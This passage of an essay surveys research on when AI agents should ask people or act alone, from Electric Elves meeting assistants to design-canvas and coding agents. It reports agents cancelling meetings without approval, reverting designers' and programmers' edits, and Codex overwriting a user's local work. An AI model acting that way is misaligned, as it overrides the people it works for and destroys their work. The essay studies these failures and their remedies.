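The reply times that Scerri and colleagues give show why five minutes was a poor limit. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a question sent to their desktop computer and an hour to answer one sent to a handheld. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a reply is equally likely to arrive in any given minute, as the researchers' calculations assume, a user at a desk fails to answer within five minutes 37% of the time, and a user with a handheld fails 92% of the time. The five-minute limit therefore usually let users at a desk decide but almost always left the decision to the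 software when users had only a handheld, although nobody had chosen to give them less say.

### Ask, wait, postpone, ask again

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single time limit with transfer-of-control strategies. Each strategy is a planned sequence of steps that either pass a decision between person and agent or change the arrangements to allow more time for it. An assistant might ask its user and wait, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and act only if the user still hasn't answered. This is a form of adjustable autonomy, and it mainly adds to LookOut's method a plan for late or missing replies.

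To compare strategies, the researchers estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, and how quickly the cost of waiting mounts up. A decision at time *t* is worth its quality minus the cost of waiting until then. For a strategy of asking the user and acting alone at time *T*, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*)[*Q*(user) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*)[*Q*(agent) − *W*(*T*)].

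*P*(*t*) describes how likely a reply is at time *t*, *Q* is the quality of a decision, *W* is the cost of waiting, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by *T*. The integral covers the cases where the user answers in time, and the rest of the formula those where the agent has to decide. The agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the expected gain from the user's better judgement.

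Postponing disrupts other people's plans, but it resets the cost of waiting to its earlier level. Suppose a user who takes an hour to reply on average has a meeting in five minutes. The user's decision is worth 100 and the agent's is worth 10, postponing by an hour costs 20, and waiting costs nothing before the meeting is due to start. If the agent asks and then acts if there is no reply after five minutes, the expected value is about 17. If it instead postpones the meeting at that point and acts only if there is still no reply an hour later, the value is about 51. But if the agent's decision is worth 90, the values are 91 and 78, so the agent shouldn't postpone the meeting to get a slightly better decision.

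Those numbers are invented, but Scerri and colleagues made similar estimates for their own meetings:

| Meeting and user's location | Agent acts alone | Asks, then acts | Asks, postpones, then acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
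| Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking and then waiting indefinitely, as the first version did, scores −277 in the best of these cases and far worse in the others. When the user is absent and has a passive role in a large meeting, asking adds nothing because an answer would probably come too late.

The assistants that people used had a more detailed version of this model. For each meeting, it specified the best step in 2,800 possible situations, which differed in factors such as where the user was, how soon the meeting would start and how often it had already been moved. It ruled out postponing a meeting a fourth time. The model assumed that any answer from the user was correct, so it did not account for the risk that someone would reply in a hurry or without the necessary facts.

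Users could add rules that the assistant had to obey regardless of what it calculated was best. Some rules forbade it to move meetings into the lunch hour. Others required it to ask users rather than act alone when they knew they would answer. No user was able or willing to write as many as ten rules. Ten rules combined from all the users eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in one version of the model, but still left the assistant many choices.

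### What changed in daily use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes on their own. The assistants also chose the speaker in five of seven auctions for research presentations and left the other two, which were unusual, to a person.

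After the new method replaced the learned rules, the four kinds of serious mistake did not happen again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Members of the group now sent very few emails about delays and often ordered lunch through their assistants.

This before-and-after comparison covered a small group that included the system's designers, so it is weak evidence of how outsiders would have fared. But the system's mistakes affected real meetings over seven months, which makes the result more informative than a laboratory trial of an hour or two. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in *Electric Elves*, later drew lessons from the project about privacy and office norms as well as autonomy. The assistants continually posted their users' locations on a web page, which was one source of unease.

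Some users also started arriving a minute or two early so that their assistant wouldn't mistakenly treat them as late and postpone the meeting. This was less trouble than correcting the assistant after it had notified everyone else. Changing their behavior to suit the software was also a coordination cost, but counting messages or corrections wouldn't reveal it.

The researchers also varied the costs in their model to see how often the assistant would ask. When the cost of keeping colleagues waiting was low, it rarely asked, because its own mistakes did little harm. As that cost rose, it asked more often, but beyond a certain point it asked less again. Waiting for an answer had become too costly, so it acted on its own even though its decision was likely to be worse than the person's. Slow replies had a similar effect, and if they were slow enough, the assistant made every decision itself.

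That may well be right for the group as a whole, since a roomful of people shouldn't lose an hour because one person hasn't looked at a phone. However, the absent person has the least say when a decision is both urgent and important. A rule that forbids the agent to act alone would restore that say, but it would also bring back the waiting that the strategy was meant to prevent.

The choice between acting and asking has become more common since then. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may move a routine appointment but shouldn't cancel an important meeting without approval. A similar mistake occurred at USC. They propose using transfer-of-control strategies for today's agents and extending them to consider whether an action can be reversed and what the agent has permission to do. Coding agents that ask for permission raise the same question of when an interruption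 is worthwhile.

### Letting the agent call on the person

In LookOut and Electric Elves, the software handled one small part of a person's work. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, suggest that an AI system should run the whole task and call on people when it needs them, much as it would call a search engine. The name refers to this arrangement, and the researchers say they don't mean it to reduce human authority.

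Before the work starts, the person fills in a questionnaire about their abilities, knowledge and preferences, and which decisions they want to approve. The AI divides the task into steps and assigns each one to itself or to the person. It should consult the person when a step needs human judgement or creativity, when the person has information it lacks, or when the person must take responsibility. In planning a trip, for example, it might check the flights and the budget itself but ask whether the traveller would rather save money or be comfortable.

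Tang and colleagues see the usual arrangement between people and AI as a bottleneck. They cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together often did worse than the AI alone at tasks where the AI was stronger. They attribute this to people still having to divide up, track and check the work, which takes attention away from the choices only people can make.

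To test this, 32 people each did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the AI in charge and one with a conventional assistant that waited for instructions. Both systems used GPT-4o. Half the participants planned trips and half outlined stories. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with the AI in charge, against 72.7% with the conventional assistant. Stories scored 68.4 against 58.6 on an automated measure, and human raters also preferred the ones made with the AI in charge. Story writers reported about a fifth less mental effort with the AI in charge. Travel planners reported somewhat less, but that difference could have been due to chance.

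One participant said the conventional assistant came with a "management burden", which resembles the complaint about explaining the codebase in Wu and colleagues' survey. But the AI-led version also followed conversational guidelines that included encouragement, humour and emoji. Its conversational style may explain some of the higher ratings for warmth and partnership, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of putting the AI in charge.

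### Who decides when a person is consulted

Under this arrangement, the agent largely decides when the person has a say. The questionnaire lets people reserve certain decisions, but the agent still has to recognise when a step involves one of them. It will ask when it is unsure, but if it is confidently wrong, it has no reason to ask, and the person may never learn that there was a decision to make. The assistant that cancelled the meeting with the division director made this kind of mistake when it applied what it had learned to a case where it should have checked.

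We can't tell from the experiment how often that happens. Its records show that the AI mostly consulted people about preferences and other real choices and seldom asked for trivial confirmations, but they don't show which questions it should have asked and didn't. A traveller may be pleased with a plan without knowing that the AI dropped a night train they would have preferred.

When an agent rarely consults people, their answers may also be worse. Mirsky and colleagues point out that it doesn't help to hand a decision to someone who lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Someone called in for a single choice has to rely on the agent's description of the options, and is less likely to see why the question matters than someone who has followed the task from the start.

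Tang and colleagues reply that people remain central because the system exists to serve them, and because their few contributions have more effect on the result. This argument has some merit. The participants who directed the conventional assistant had more formal control, but they used some of it to write prompts and check details, and their plans were worse. Like Aghion and Tirole's boss, someone who leaves small decisions to others may have more influence over the large ones. But the experiment mainly measured how well the system served people's interests, which is different from how much control they had over it.

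Letting people decide in advance when the agent must ask meets part of the objection. Electric Elves users did this with rules that the software had to satisfy in every situation its model covered. Human Tool instead puts the person's answers into a language model's instructions. This allows much looser wording but offers no comparable guarantee, because the model has to interpret the answers. Mirsky and colleagues want users to be able to limit an agent's choices without listing every action, and argue that greater autonomy for the agent shouldn't replace respect for those limits. A short rule such as "never cancel a meeting without my approval" would have prevented both mistaken cancellations at USC, including the one that followed an unanswered question. It would not have helped with the meeting that the software moved almost 50 times, because nobody had thought to forbid repeated rescheduling.

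People also need a way to intervene when the agent hasn't asked them. LookOut had its icon for this, and Electric Elves users could watch an auction and step in. Some participants in the Human Tool study said they felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where people can review the work. Fixed checkpoints would at least not depend on the agent recognising when it is uncertain. An experiment could test whether they are enough by including a few choices that participants care about but haven't mentioned, and counting how many the agent makes without asking.

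## A shared design canvas: what designers do when the agent undoes their edits

Electric Elves and Human Tool consulted people mainly when the software determined that it needed their input. Designers who share a canvas with an agent can change the design without being asked, while the agent is working on it. Son and colleagues studied two groups of professional designers in this position. After the first group's agent undid some of the designers' changes, the researchers rebuilt it to preserve such changes. The second group worked directly on the canvas during about a third of the agent's runs.

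### An agent that could not tell whose edit it was

Figma is a program for designing web pages and apps. The researchers added an agent to it that took spoken requests and carried them out on the canvas one step at a time, while a small character showed where it was working. The agent had up to ten cycles to finish each request. In each cycle, a language model chose from 38 operations, such as drawing a rectangle or moving an element. The agent then compared the canvas before and after to judge whether it had completed its plan.

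Ten designers worked with this agent for 15 minutes on one section of a web page and 25 minutes on a whole page. All of them said watching its steps made them feel they were working with it, rather than handing over a job and reviewing the result. One saw the direction the agent was taking at the top of the page and started collecting reference images for the next section. Most also wanted to join in, and one said, "I wanted to just jump in and show it."

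When designers edited the canvas while the agent was running, the before-and-after comparison didn't separate their changes from the agent's. Suppose the plan calls for a blue button and the designer turns it green. The agent may treat the green button as a failed step of its own and turn it blue again. Designers whose edits were reverted or misread this way avoided touching the canvas while the agent was running. They shared their ideas for working alongside it only in the interview afterwards.

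Six of the ten said other agents had already made them reluctant to interrupt, because they feared a change halfway through would derail the work. Designers may therefore make few edits at first, even with a new agent that handles edits well.

The button label example suggests that a few reversals could be enough to make a designer stop editing directly. If edits don't have to be announced, as in Figma, editing directly is quicker than asking only if the agent undoes fewer than about one edit in five. A designer who remembers ten edits, one of them undone, might put the chance at 10%. If the agent undoes the next edit, the estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. If it also undoes the one after that, the estimate is 3 in 12, or 25%. Asking now seems quicker, so the designer asks the agent for every change. But a designer who no longer edits directly can't see whether the agent still undoes edits,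 and so may not notice when an update fixes the problem.

### How CLEO separates the designer's edits from its own

The researchers called the rebuilt agent CLEO, for Collaborative Linked Executive Operator. It handles edits in three stages.

The first covers the time between requests. The agent is idle then, so any change since its last run must be the designer's. When a new request arrives, CLEO compares the canvas it left behind with the current one and summarises the differences.

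The second stage covers the time when both are working. CLEO compares the operations it carried out, and the results they returned, with what is now on the canvas. If it made a button blue and the button is now green, it attributes the change to the designer. It then summarizes its own actions and the designer's separately. The comparison can miss some edits, because CLEO gets detailed data only about the outermost elements. For anything nested inside them, it relies more on comparing images of the canvas.

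In the third stage, CLEO decides whether to change its plan. It keeps the plan unless the designer's action contradicts the overall goal or shows a fundamental change of direction, and it gives priority to anything the designer has said in the meantime. For example, CLEO would keep its plan if the designer turned a button green, but would probably change it if the designer replaced a sign-up page with a photo gallery.

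CLEO's instructions forbid it to delete, revert or "fix" the designer's changes unless the designer asks. If the designer has already done part of the job, CLEO should do only the rest. Designers can also give CLEO new instructions while it works, or stop it with a button.

All of this depends on a language model following written instructions, so it makes reversals less likely but can't rule them out. The instructions also do more to preserve an edit than to interpret it. A designer who turns one button green may want only that button green, or may want the agent to change the rest to match. CLEO is instructed not to update the plan for styling changes, so the other buttons could well stay blue. Son and colleagues recommend that future agents consider how widely the designer wants an edit to apply.

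### What designers did while CLEO worked

Twelve designers, averaging 4.2 years of professional experience, tried CLEO. After a warm-up, they spent 30 minutes filling an empty section of a portfolio site and 40 minutes designing a start-up's web page from scratch. After a day's break, they watched clips of their sessions and explained what they were doing and why.

The researchers counted each complete run of the agent in response to a request as one turn. They collected 255 turns, between 12 and 33 per designer, and sorted what the designers did into five categories.

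| What the designer did while the agent was running | Share of the 255 turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent without stepping in | 70.20% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked directly on the canvas, on the agent's task or its output | 33.73% |
| Gave the agent a new instruction | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent before it finished | 7.06% |

The shares add up to 207% because one turn can fall into several categories. A designer might watch the agent, correct a heading, tell the agent to match the others to it, and then go off to look for photographs. That turn would count in each of the first four rows, and 26 turns fell into exactly those four categories.

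In 76 turns, or 29.8%, the designer left the agent alone from start to finish. In another 64, the designer watched at least part of the time but never stepped in. In total, designers didn't intervene in 140 turns, or 55%.

Designers often worked directly and gave the agent a new instruction in the same turn. Of the 86 turns that included direct work, 45 also included a new instruction. In the 169 turns without direct work, designers gave instructions only 23 times. Over a longer task, people combine direct intervention and delegation. The label example treated them as alternatives, which works for a single small change.

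The 86 turns include five kinds of direct work. Designers edited the same element as the agent, finished a part of the job that it hadn't reached, or made a change to show what they wanted. They also copied pieces of its unfinished output for their own use, or duplicated the whole design and edited the copy elsewhere. The agent is much less likely to undo work on a copy because it continues with the original. So the 33.73% doesn't measure how often designers trusted CLEO with an edit to shared work.

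### What made them step in

Stepping in always followed a period of watching. The researchers identified six triggers, some of which led only to certain responses.

| Trigger | Share of turns | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work fell below an acceptable standard | 15.29% | Edit, instruct or stop |
| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | 15.29% | Instruct or stop |
| The designer wanted to see or use results sooner | 14.51% | Edit |
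| The agent took the request in an unintended direction | 10.59% | Edit, instruct or stop |
| The work was ready for fine detail | 9.80% | Edit |
| Unfinished work gave the designer a new idea | 4.31% | Edit |

Only two of the six triggers concern mistakes or misunderstandings by the agent. If each trigger counts once per turn, these two make up about 37% of the total. A more accurate agent would remove some reasons for stepping in but leave most of them. Many designers found out what they wanted only when they saw the agent's half-finished version.

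What designers did next depended on four things, including whether they knew what the agent could do and how busy they were. Those who didn't know what it could do often kept watching to find out, even when something went wrong. Designers with nothing else to do tended to edit, those with work of similar importance gave an instruction, and those absorbed in their own work left the agent alone.

The third was whether showing was easier than explaining, as it often was with spacing. The fourth was what designers expected from the agent. They edited if they thought it would succeed with their direct help, spoke if they thought it would understand, and stopped it if they thought it couldn't do the job or if they didn't know how else to intervene.

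Four designers described another option, which was to leave a problem they had noticed because they had their own work to do and correcting the agent felt like a burden. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model likewise lets small mistakes stand.

These explanations come from people recalling their own behaviour with the help of video. The researchers also revised their account until it fitted all 255 turns, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

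### Did respecting edits bring the designers back?

In the first study, designers whose edits went wrong then held back, which is good reason to think that failed interventions discourage later ones. But the study involved ten people for 40 minutes each. The second study shows that designers will edit alongside a running agent that takes account of their edits.

We can't tell how much of this was due to CLEO, because nobody did the same tasks with the older agent. The second group also had more experience and time, and could stop or redirect the agent partway through. A better test would randomly assign designers to CLEO or to a version that can't tell their edits from its own, then count their direct edits before and after the agent first undoes one.

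*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) reports a closer comparison. In one version of the system, a person and an agent share a workspace such as a text editor, and the agent is notified whenever the person changes something. The other version makes them take turns and locks the person's screen while the agent works. Professional travel planners and data analysts, 20 of each, used both versions with the same agent.

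Travel planners rated their satisfaction at 3.95 out of 5 when they could act at any time and 3.55 when they had to take turns with the agent. Data analysts' ratings were 4.25 and 3.55. In both groups, 70% preferred being able to act at any time, although the quality of the results hardly differed. Everyone used the turn-taking version first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The experiment tested whether people like being able to step in, but not what they do after an agent undoes their work.

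*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) adds evidence from a simulation in which people supervised an agent that booked flights, paid bills and set alarms. Before each action, participants could approve it, comment on it, or override it by picking another action from a list and filling in the details themselves. The agent carried out an override exactly as specified, but it had to interpret a comment. Participants used overrides 445 times and comments, including those made after an action, 254 times, even though filling in a form by hand is more work than typing a sentence. The study didn't vary how reliable overrides were, so it doesn't prove that people chose them for their certainty.

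### Pausing the agent first

An agent that acts only when the person isn't acting has fewer chances to overwrite an edit. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension built on this principle. The agent highlights the button or box it intends to use next and explains why, then waits up to five seconds before acting. The user can reject the step, pause the agent, do something by hand and let the agent resume. CowPilot records the user's clicks and typing, translates them into the agent's own list of actions and adds them to the agent's history. The user doesn't have to tell the agent what has changed, but does have to pause and restart it.

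On 27 web tasks, the agent succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% with a person who could step in. People working without the agent succeeded 89% of the time and took about ten steps per task. When they shared the work with the agent, they took only 1.1. The test was small, and the users were three of the researchers, who knew the system well. With a much weaker language model, people had to take nearly half the steps and succeeded 81% of the time, less often than on their own.

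In a larger follow-up, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people in 400 sessions with CowPilot and sorted the participants into four groups by how they intervened. One group rarely stepped in, another stepped in often, and a third made brief corrections and handed the task back. The fourth usually waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves.

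Some CowPilot users stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of its errors. In Son and colleagues' first study, bad experiences made designers step in less. This may be because the designers had seen their own corrections fail, while CowPilot's users could pause the agent and fix its mistakes. An unreliable agent gives people a reason to intervene more, as long as they expect the intervention to work.

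### More chances to intervene can mean more work

Even when an agent respects people's changes, deciding when to make them takes effort. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) tested a document editor in which an agent proposes a research plan as an editable list of steps. Users can rewrite the steps, assign each one to the agent or themselves, and correct the agent's results before it continues. Sixteen researchers found the editor easier to steer than a chatbot with the same abilities (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5) and did not find it significantly harder to use. They spent 15.2% of the session correcting results, compared with 3.1% with the chatbot, but less time just reading them.

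Most of them still assigned every step to the agent, including the steps Cocoa had reserved for them. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do the steps by hand. Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as deep reading and working out the main idea. So a single lab session may understate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

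After a major edit to one step, Cocoa replaced the later steps with new ones, and users sometimes wanted the old ones back. CLEO avoids this by keeping its plan, but the plan may then include steps that no longer make sense.

Telling an agent about a change doesn't ensure that it will use the information. In 150 sessions with 99 people, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of sessions and failures to keep track of the situation in 40%, even though their system reported changes automatically. Direct changes to the workspace made up 21% to 32% of people's actions, depending on the task. The share was highest when people were writing about related research for a paper, which was also the task they found least satisfying. They had firm views on how to organise the papers and often had to guide the agent step by step. So people may edit often because they feel free to, or because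 the agent needs constant correction.

The clearest evidence that involvement burdens users comes from an experiment by He and colleagues with 248 people. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could supervise its actions, some could do both and some neither. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising actions increased effort.

User involvement improved the results on only some tasks. When a plan wrongly combined two currency transactions in one step, editing improved it. In the Japan trip task, where the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary, supervising its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. But three of the six plans were already perfect, and editing made all three worse on average. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when participants could change nothing, and 75% when they could edit the plan but not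 the actions. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old at the time. A better model would produce fewer flawed plans, so people's edits would more often make a good plan worse.

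## Code files edited by both a programmer and an agent

A programmer and a coding agent share a folder of ordinary files rather than a canvas. Any program on the computer can change those files, and the agent doesn't automatically find out when they change.

The agent's language model works from a transcript of the session, which holds the programmer's requests, the agent's actions and the text of each file the agent has opened. If the programmer edits a file after the agent has opened it, the model keeps working from the old text until the agent reopens the file or the agent's software adds a notice about the change to the transcript.

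Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its code requires a total above $50, so a customer who spends exactly $50 is charged for delivery. A programmer fixes the line while an agent is adding a members' discount to the same file.

| Time | What happens | Delivery rule in the saved file |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the file | total > 50 |
| 10:04 | The programmer corrects the rule and saves | total >= 50 |
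| 10:06 | The agent adds the discount to the text it read at 10:00 and saves the whole file | total > 50 |

The fix lasted two minutes before the old rule was back in the file. No error appears, because the old rule is valid code. The programmer may well have tested the fix at 10:04 and seen it work, so they would have little reason to check it again.

The fix disappeared because the agent overwrote the whole file. Many coding agents can also replace a single passage, which would have added the discount without changing the delivery rule. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes the design of one agent, calls overwriting whole files "a common failure mode when agents reconstruct files from memory".

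Database researchers call this a lost update, and they were writing about it by the 1970s. Suppose two bank clerks both read a balance of $100. One adds a $50 deposit and saves $150, then the other adds a $20 deposit and saves $120, so the first deposit is lost. A database can prevent this by making the second clerk wait until the first has finished. It can also let both work and reject the second save because the balance has changed since that clerk read it.

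The user who started the Cursor thread *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files* was losing edits in much the same way. This user would ask the agent for changes, correct some of them by hand and accept the result, but the agent's next edits would undo the corrections. The user also lost edits made before sending a request. A second user explained that manual changes "are not part of the chat session". Cursor's release notes for version 0.45, on the changelog page *Agent is ready and UI refresh*, had announced that the agent could see recent changes, but the second user said that recent versions hadn't behaved that way.

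Many programmers edit code during a session with an agent. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a collection of real coding sessions and found changes by the user in 59% of them.

### Remedies and what they cost the programmer

Telling the agent about each edit requires no new software, but the programmer has to remember to do it every time. It may also help less than expected. Tan and colleagues changed code while four models were working on it, either silently or with a message from a simulated user. One model solved more tasks with the message than without it, and the other three solved slightly fewer. But these changes were designed to obstruct the task, so a message about a helpful fix might help more.

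A tool can also refuse to save over a file that has changed since the agent read it, just as a database rejects the second clerk's save. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* records the time of each read for this purpose. *Orchestral AI* (2026), which presents a framework for building agents, compares fingerprints of the file's contents instead. In either case, the agent gets an error message with instructions to read the file again. In the delivery example, it would then find the corrected rule and add the discount to the new version without the programmer having to do anything.

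Claude Code used to reject every edit to a file that had changed since the agent read it. Since version 2.1.208, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, it allows the edit if the passage to be replaced still matches the current file exactly and unambiguously, and it adds a note that the file contains other changes. An agent can therefore add a discount further down the file, but an agent trying to replace the old delivery rule finds no match and has to read the file again.

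This saves some rereading but leaves more to the model's judgement. If the programmer has switched the prices at the top of the file from dollars to cents, the agent could still insert a five-dollar discount further down as "5" instead of "500". Under certain conditions, newer models can also overwrite a whole file they haven't read in the session.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents by replacing the model with a script that wrote to files after someone else had changed them. Claude Code's file-writing tool rejected the write, but the tools in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overwrote the other person's edit. All three agents overwrote the edit when the script used the shell, the command line agents use to run other programs.

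When a real model controlled the agent, however, the programmer's edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model either read the file again or only added text to the end. If those runs are typical, the failure rate is probably below about 3%. They were short tests with a single model, so the rate may be higher in long sessions. At a 3% failure rate, and with no need to tell the agent about the edit, changing the button label by hand would take about 25 seconds on average, compared with 57 seconds for asking the agent to do it.

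Software can also notify the agent of outside edits before it tries to write, as Cursor promised in its release notes. This takes no effort from the programmer if the agent interprets the notice correctly. In the forum post *Agent trying to do git diff/git status at the end of each task*, a Cursor user describes an agent that checked for changes at the end of almost every task using git, the program most developers use to store a project's history. The agent mistook the user's manual edits for unintended changes and tried to revert them.

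That agent had up-to-date information but didn't know that the user had made the edits on purpose. Some programmers write standing rules to keep agents from reverting such edits. *Agent rules for git* (steipete, 2025) allows agents to revert a file only if they made the change or someone explicitly asked them to. Such a rule takes a minute to write, but the agent still has to work out which changes are its own.

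Git can also give the agent a separate working copy, called a worktree, and Claude Code has a built-in tool for creating one. The programmer and the agent then can't overwrite each other's edits while they work. When their work is merged, git compares both copies with the version they started from. In the delivery example, it would keep the programmer's rule and the agent's discount because they are on different lines. If both had changed the same line, someone would have to choose between the two versions. Until the merge, the agent works without the programmer's fix. The longer the copies stay separate, the more differences there may be to reconcile.

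*Aegis OS* (2026) reports a test in which three agents added features to the same file. When they wrote to it directly, only the last agent's work survived, but merging their changes kept all three features. A merge based only on text can still fail, as in another of the paper's tests, where two changes to different lines merged without a conflict but produced a program that would not compile.

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) merge changes continuously. In a typical CRDT document, every character has a permanent identity, and each edit is a small instruction such as 'insert "=" after this ">"'. Every copy ends up with the same text, whatever order the instructions arrive in. The programmer just types, but the agent has to send small edits to the shared document instead of saving whole files, which limits the choice of editors and agents.

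CRDTs don't guarantee that the merged code makes sense. *AgentRoom* (2026) cites an earlier CRDT system with a 5–10% rate of semantic conflicts, where the text merges but the changes don't fit together. *AgentRoom* reports none in its main tests, which involved only agents and had each one announce which file it was working on. If a programmer had to announce files too, that would bring back some of the coordination work that automatic merging removes.

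### When the agent doesn't know the reason for a change

All of these remedies protect an edit from accidental loss, but an agent can also decide that an edit is wrong and undo it. Nobody can tell from the line "total >= 50" alone whether the shop promises free delivery at $50 or only above it.

Tan and colleagues gave nine models 200 programming tasks and, while the agents worked, made small edits to the relevant code that conflicted with the task. They had first checked that nearly all of these edits would block the correct solution. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Harmless edits lowered it by only 0.1 points across seven of the models, but an agent can discard a harmless edit and still solve the task, so this result doesn't show whether the agents kept those edits.

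In a small sample of runs with conflicting edits, GPT 5.5 removed or replaced the last edit 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 80% of the time. This was the right response because those edits were wrong. But a correct edit can look just as wrong to an agent that doesn't know the reason for it, and the experiment didn't test such edits. As agents get better at noticing changes, mistakenly undoing correct edits may become a bigger problem than lost updates.

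It is even harder to see the reason for a deletion, because there is no line left to question. Pan, in *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent*, describes a programmer who removes an unused module on Tuesday. On Wednesday a new agent session finds that the project lacks a small helper function and writes the module again under the same name. Pan gives several other examples:

- An agent brings back a software package that the team replaced six months earlier.
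- It restores a test that someone deleted for being unreliable.
- It merges two services that the team had separated after an outage.
- It "simplifies" the code by removing a safeguard that only one customer's data requires.

The agent's information is up to date in all of these cases, so reading the files again wouldn't help. Pan argues that git's history wouldn't help much either, because agents rarely consult it unless asked and it records what changed but not why. The essay relies on examples rather than measurements, and whether the history explains a change depends on what people write. Each commit (a saved set of changes) has a message where a programmer can explain a deletion in a sentence, though someone would still have to get the agent to read it.

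A team can instead put its reasons in an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every session, but these files also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that two agents usually followed an outdated instruction even when all the existing code did something else. With an added sentence giving existing code priority over documentation, the agents followed the code about nine times out of ten across 40 projects.

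That sentence could lead agents to ignore a note about deleted code. Suppose the file tells agents not to use a certain date package, and one of them adds it anyway. The package is now part of the existing code, so the next agent has a reason to ignore the note. An automated check that rejects any change containing the package would be more reliable, but someone has to write one for each decision worth protecting.

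### The case for a single writer

Sending every change through the agent would avoid several of these problems. At 10:04, the programmer would type "orders of exactly $50 should get free delivery" instead of editing the file. The agent would add the correction to its own version, so there would be no second version to lose. The request would also record the reason for the change, and the agent could run its usual tests, which a programmer correcting a single character might skip.

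*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team built a software product over five months without anyone writing code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex agents that produced about a million lines. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though no team built the same product by hand for comparison.

The team adopted the rule to force itself to build better tools for the agents, not to prevent lost updates. Even so, it gained some of the advantages of a single writer. The team stored plans and decision logs alongside the code, because information that an agent can't reach while working "effectively doesn't exist" for it. The team also turned many of its preferences into automated checks that applied to all the code at once, with error messages that explained how to fix the problem.

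But the team had many agent runs rather than a single writer, and the product could run from a separate worktree for each change. The *Aegis OS* test showed that agents can overwrite one another's work just as they can overwrite a person's. A team could rule out conflicts completely only by letting one agent make one change at a time, and it would then lose the speed of working in parallel.

The other advantages don't require a single writer either. A team can run the same tests on every change before merging it, whoever wrote it. Git records the author, date and content of each commit, whether it comes from a person or an agent.

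A programmer who has agreed not to edit the code depends on the agent to understand every correction. If the agent misreads "free delivery from $50" the first time, it may misread the correction too, and the programmer can't type the missing character without breaking the agreement. When Codex failed at something, Lopopolo's team asked what capability it lacked and had Codex build it. This may be worthwhile in a codebase of a million lines, but it is a lot of work to fix one character.

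The team's early progress was slower than it expected. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated most of that work. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the design of an entirely agent-written program stays coherent over years.

The programmer also depends on the agent being available. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that Cursor is now called Grok Build. The tool now belongs to SpaceX, and OpenAI had planned to end its access to OpenAI's models on 12 November 2026. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the access has continued past that date, but only temporarily. Grok Build's users can choose other models, but a team that could correct its code only through one company's model would have to switch or wait if it lost access.

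A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that the tools around an agent should direct human input to where it matters most rather than try to eliminate it. In the delivery example, the programmer knows what the shop promised its customers and has already found the line to fix. Asking the agent to fix it adds a chance of misunderstanding and provides little except a record.

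Git can provide that record, but only for committed work. In the forum post *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user reports that Codex replaced local files with old code from the repository. The user had no backup, and searched git's records, the editor's history and the disk without finding anything to restore.

The programmer in the delivery example could commit the fix at 10:04 with a message about the $50 promise. Committing it might take 15 seconds. The agent could still overwrite the rule two minutes later, but the commit history would contain both versions and the reason for the change, so the programmer could restore the fix without explaining it to the agent.

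## Permission prompts and interruptions in Claude Code

If an agent overwrites a committed fix, the programmer can restore it, but a permission prompt lets the programmer refuse the overwrite beforehand. Until August 2026, Claude Code showed these prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes that default as deliberately conservative, since the agent asked before every file write and shell command.

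### Why approval takes more time as agents do more

Approving an agent's work takes longer with every action, while the time needed to change a label by hand stays about the same however much the agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that each user request led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. A typical session has about four requests, which makes some 40 actions.

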